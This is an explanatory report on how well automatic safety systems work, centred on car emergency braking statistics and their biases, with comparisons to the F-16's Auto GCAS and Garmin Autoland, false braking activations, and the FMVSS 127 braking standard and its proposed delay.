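Equipment records don't show how far each car travelled, or in what traffic. PARTS therefore used the cars that another vehicle had hit from behind as a control group, on the assumption that a car's own emergency braking has no effect on whether someone else runs into it. Let *S* be the number of cars that struck the vehicle ahead and *C* the number struck from behind, with subscripts for equipped and unequipped cars. Then

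reduction = 1 − (*S*ₑ/*C*ₑ) / (*S*ᵤ/*C*ᵤ)

If unequipped cars strike other vehicles 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and equipped cars do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

| Model years | All front-to-rear crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 45.5% | 49.1% | 36.1% |
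| 2021–2023 | 51.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% |
| 2015–2023 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |

The improvement for all crashes is statistically significant, but those in the two injury columns are not. The report's summary gives the rise for all crashes as 44% to 53%. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), put the rise at 46% to 52%. That analysis also found that cars with AEB had about 4% fewer front-to-rear crashes for every 1,000 pounds less they weighed.

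PARTS found a smaller reduction in fatal and serious crashes than in all crashes, and the margin of error (36.2% to 46.9%) is entirely below the estimate for all crashes. The reduction ought to be largest for serious crashes, because late braking should turn some of them into minor ones. A likely reason for the smaller reduction is that serious crashes tend to start at higher speeds, where the car has to recognise the obstacle from much further away.

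Studies with other methods give similar results. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* covers an IIHS study that counted rear-end crashes per registered pickup truck in 25 states and found 43% fewer for trucks with AEB. NTSB chair Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, cites a 2017 IIHS finding that rear-end crashes dropped 50% in vehicles with both AEB and a collision warning.

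AEB is much less effective for pedestrians. In the PARTS data, it reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5%. The estimated reduction for fatal and serious injuries was 10.0%, but there were too few crashes to rule out no effect. If a pedestrian steps into the road well inside a car's stopping distance, braking can only reduce the impact speed, even with perfect detection.

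### How far to trust the 49%

Early buyers of AEB may have been more careful drivers. The control group accounts for differences in how far and where people drive, because even careful drivers get hit from behind in heavy traffic, but not for differences in how closely they follow the car in front. If people who paid extra for AEB also kept longer gaps, their driving accounts for some of the 49% reduction. This bias should shrink as AEB becomes standard equipment, yet the estimate rose in the newer model years, when hardly any cars lacked AEB and could serve as a comparison. New cars also crash less for other reasons, so for model years 2020 onwards PARTS subtracted an estimate of that effect.

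The PARTS data show which cars had AEB when they left the factory, but not whether drivers had switched it off. The 49% figure therefore measures the effect of fitting AEB, which is probably somewhat smaller than the effect of keeping it on.

A less obvious weakness is that AEB may affect the control group. A car that brakes hard by itself may be hit from behind, whether or not there was a real hazard ahead. PARTS would count that crash as evidence of more exposure to traffic, which makes AEB look better. If AEB made cars 10% more likely to be hit from behind, the real reduction in striking crashes would be 44%. The risk of being hit from behind would have to nearly double to cancel the whole benefit, which is implausible, and PARTS cites comparisons based on miles travelled in support of its control group. But the control-group method cannot measure the harm from false activation, because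 it counts the resulting crashes as exposure to traffic.

### Auto GCAS and the last possible moment

Fighter pilots fly towards the ground on purpose, so a system that prevents ground collisions has to avoid interrupting them. Auto GCAS, the F-16 system described earlier as a trusted controller behind an untrusted one, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when the predicted path is about to touch the ground.

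An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 220 metres of height in a 5 *g* pull-up, ignoring the time to roll upright, and about 130 metres more for each second the pilot waits. A pilot who intends to recover therefore has to start pulling up before the aircraft is 220 metres above the ground. If the pilot hasn't done so by then, they may be unconscious, confused about which way is up, fixed on a target or wrong about the height. All of these call for the same manoeuvre, so the system does not need to identify the cause. Defence Blog notes that the protection works in the same way for a distracted pilot and an unconscious one, and that pilots can override it.

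According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command for its fighter fleet, the specification requires the automatic ground collision avoidance system to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Intervening earlier would leave more margin, but it would also interrupt legitimate low-altitude attacks and give pilots a reason to switch the system off.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS made its first save soon after the Air Force began installing it in September 2014, recovering an aircraft from a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another save, in which a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness under high *g* and the system recovered the aircraft automatically.

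The highest published count, 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots, is in *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The two pages probably date from different times, since an earlier Lockheed Martin tally was 9 aircraft and 10 pilots.

These counts cover only successes, with no comparison group and no figure for flights on which the system intervened wrongly or too late. Even so, each save is better evidence than a similar claim about a car, because the system waits so long to intervene that the pilot had very little time left to recover alone. The laboratory says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent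 nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is an estimate from the organisation that developed the system, and a dozen saves cannot confirm it. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives the same 75% but adds that such crashes cause only 26% of aircraft losses, so the system would prevent a much smaller share of aircraft losses than of deaths.

### Why a car can seldom wait as long

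An aircraft diving at the ground must pull up to avoid a crash, while a car approaching an obstacle can usually either brake or steer. The last moment at which braking would work differs from the last moment at which steering would.

Suppose a driver has to move 2 metres sideways to clear a stopped car, the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in any direction, and steering and braking each take 0.3 seconds to begin. The sideways movement takes another 0.76 seconds at any speed, because √(2·2/7) = 0.76. At 72 mph, the driver must start to steer at least 34 metres or so from the car, or start to brake at least 84 metres from it. In the 50 metres between those points, a driver who plans to swerve can still avoid the car, but braking alone can no longer prevent a collision for a driver who hasn't seen it. A system that waited until swerving could not avoid the car either would start braking at 34 metres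 and hit it at about 59 mph.

At low speed, by contrast, a car needs less distance to stop than to steer clear. At 20 mph it needs about 8 metres to stop and 9 metres to steer clear, so it can still stop when it has just become too late to steer. With these figures, the two distances are equal at about 24 mph. The actual speed varies with the tyres, the road and the width of the obstacle, but the principle helps to explain why emergency braking in town traffic can start late and still prevent the collision. On a motorway, the designer has to accept some unnecessary braking, accept some collisions, or find out more about the driver.

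Auto GCAS has other advantages over automatic braking in cars. It can locate terrain from a stored map, and the sky above a diving fighter is usually empty, so pulling up rarely risks a collision. A car has to detect obstacles with its own sensors, and may have another car 20 metres behind it that could hit it if it brakes hard.

### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands and stops. The Air Current explains that a pilot or passenger can start it with one button. It can also start by itself after sustained use of emergency descent mode, which brings the aircraft down when cabin pressure becomes abnormally low.

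Garmin Autoland's first reported emergency use came on 20 December 2025, six years after its introduction. According to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), a Beechcraft King Air B200 was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet and later landed safely near Denver.

ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that an "onboard emergency autoland system was activated". The statement does not specify who or what activated the system, or whether the pilots were conscious. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that, according to the chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system came on by itself after the cabin altitude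 exceeded safe levels. The decision in the headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* was the crew's choice to let the system continue. The pilots were not incapacitated, although the automated radio messages said they were.

Autoland in effect inferred the pilots' condition from their behaviour. Low cabin pressure followed by a long automatic descent often means that nobody is able to fly, but it can also happen when a healthy crew is wearing oxygen masks and working through a problem. The inference was wrong but did little harm, because landing at a suitable airport was reasonable in either case. It did mislead controllers, who heard that the pilots were incapacitated and could not reach them to check.

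One landing shows that the complete system can work in service, including in a situation that may not have been its designers' main concern, but it is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Partial automation has no comparable record

At the March 2026 hearing on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, Homendy contrasted AEB with partial automation, for which she said the evidence was "not as promising". IIHS had reported in 2024 that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, and she repeated its conclusion that the systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Her statement gives the IIHS finding official support but adds no separate crash data.

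The PARTS data on lane assistance show a similar pattern. Lane departure warning alone did not significantly reduce run-off-road crashes. Cars that also had lane keeping, which steers briefly when the car drifts, had 5.3% fewer of these crashes and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injury. Cars that had lane centring as well, the continuous steering used in Level 2, showed no clear further benefit, with reductions of 4.4% and 10.6% respectively.

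The IIHS null result is strong evidence against a large overall benefit from partial automation, but it doesn't show whether the systems help or harm while they are on. Both kinds of study compare cars that have a feature with cars that don't, and drivers use partial automation for only part of their driving. Suppose they use it for 20% of their miles, mostly on motorways, and those miles account for 10% of their crashes. A system that halved the crashes on those miles would cut total crashes by 5%, and one that raised them by half would add 5%. Either change could be hard to detect among differences between drivers, models and insurance groups.

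Comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off can overstate its benefit. If drivers used the system only on motorways, and a motorway mile carried a third of the crash risk of an average mile, a system with no effect would look three times as safe as ordinary driving. Drivers also tend to take over when the road gets difficult, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. A fair test would compare the same drivers on the same roads and count every crash within a few seconds of the system switching off as a crash with it on.

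Partial automation is also being added to safer cars than AEB was, since a new car with hands-free steering nearly always has AEB too. To reduce crashes further, the steering has to prevent ones that AEB would not. It may also make drivers less attentive, and Homendy cited several studies as evidence. In one, by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers learned the sequence of attention warnings and found opportunities to do other things. Homendy said she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids lane centring because she knows she would get distracted.

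### Braking for nothing

The clearest account of false activation concerns heavy trucks. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. Some had stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active in late 2026. Truckers commenting on a proposed rule said that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves had triggered braking. The manufacturer Paccar had also recently issued a recall over automatic brakes.

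Passenger cars have had similar problems. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software update could cause false warnings and unexpected emergency braking. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after 278 complaints about unexplained braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs.

None of these numbers gives a rate. Eighteen complaints could mean 18 events or several thousand, since a driver who feels a sharp jolt on an empty road may never report it. Some complaints may also describe correct braking for a hazard that the driver missed. Manufacturers could measure false activations much better by saving a few seconds of camera images from each automatic braking event and having people check a random sample.

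A false activation usually does less damage than a missed obstacle, but it can happen far more often, as in the earlier example of 100,000 bridges and signs. The damage also depends on the vehicle. Lewie Pugh of the truckers' association OOIDA told a House committee in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop differently from a trailer of paper towels. After several false stops, a driver may switch the system off, but any later crashes will still be recorded as those of an equipped vehicle.

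### A standard that present systems may not meet

By the end of 2023, 20 manufacturers were fitting automatic emergency braking (AEB) to at least 95% of their new US vehicles under a voluntary agreement from 2016. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, cites critics who object that a voluntary agreement does not guarantee that the systems work well.

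NHTSA's answer was Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out its main requirements for new cars and light trucks:

- avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph
- brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph
- brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect them in daylight and in darkness

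NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. In its 2024 announcement, the agency called the technology "mature enough to require" and expected many vehicles to meet the standard early.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and warns that the standard would make cars brake erratically. NHTSA made small changes to the rule in November 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) describes them as clarifying the warning signals and correcting an error in a pedestrian test. The trade group sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

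On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although some reports, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, describe the extension as already decided. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models had difficulty at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, the agency is also inviting evidence on whether unexpected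 braking is a significant safety risk.

A car travelling at 62 mph needs about 63 metres to stop, according to the stopping formula used earlier, so to meet the standard its software must reliably detect an obstacle at that distance. The Mach-E in Philadelphia first detected the stationary Elantra at 15 metres. Braking for obstacles four times further away will either require better sensors or cause more false activations, so the manufacturers' warning about erratic braking is plausible for the equipment many cars now carry. The warning is a weaker argument against the standard itself, since a deadline several years off is meant to get better equipment into cars.

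Both BlueCruise crashes happened at more than 70 mph, above the maximum speed at which the standard requires a car to avoid contact, though a car built to the standard would still have had to brake. A car that can stop from 62 mph within 63 metres would hit an obstacle at about 38 mph if it were travelling at 72 mph and recognised the obstacle at the same distance.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous corner

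Suppose that 2% of potential front-to-rear crashes involve a stationary vehicle at night on a fast road, and that AEB prevents none of them. It must then prevent 50.1% of the others to reach the average reduction of 49.1%. If the system also made drivers so confident that the number of these night crashes doubled, the same average would require a 52.1% reduction in the rest. A researcher who sees only the average cannot distinguish the two systems, although the second doubles the number of crashes in the conditions where people are most likely to die.

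PARTS divided its results by lighting, weather, speed limit and other conditions, but it tested each condition separately, and a corner case usually combines several. Its main AEB analysis covers only two-vehicle crashes, which would exclude the chain of collisions in Philadelphia. PARTS, whose partners do not include Tesla, also pools data across manufacturers to keep them anonymous, so one company's unusually poor system would lower the average slightly and outsiders could not identify it.

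Such a corner case can result from a sensible decision. Ford's 65 mph cut-off may well prevent more harm than it causes across all drivers, but the harm it does cause falls on the few who come upon a stopped car above that speed and expect their own car to slow down.

Track tests can assess automatic braking at high speed and in the dark more directly than crash records can, because a tester can put a stationary target in a dark lane and repeat the approach at increasing speeds. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light, while average effectiveness in the PARTS data was improving from one group of model years to the next.
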